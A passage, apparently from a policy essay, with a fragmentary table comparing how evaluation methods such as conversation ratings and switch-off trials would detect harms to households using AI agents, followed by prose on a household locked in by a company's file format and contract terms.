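| Decision process and change of direction | Finds no problem | Catches it if the examiner asks about other providers | Catches it if the examiner compares other policies | Catches it |
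| EU bans | Find no problem | Miss it | Catch it only if the harm is significant | Doubtful, because the threat is open |
| Switch-off, or explaining and reversing a decision | Finds no problem in a switch-off, but the family may fail to explain a decision | Catches the difficulty of leaving | Switch-off misses it; explaining the choice may expose it | Reveals the danger only if the family tries it beforehand |

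Ratings of conversations would probably miss the threat because the family has no false belief about its situation and hasn't handed its judgement to the AI. It gives in because the alternative is worse.

The locked-in household is the easiest to overlook. Its agent may be polite, honest and good at its job, so neither the conversations nor the model's behaviour would give cause for concern. The household is locked in by the company's file format and contract. A switch-off trial would show how hard it is to leave, but not whether the company may triple its price next week. Somebody also has to read the contract to check the notice period, the limits on price rises and the promise to hand over records.
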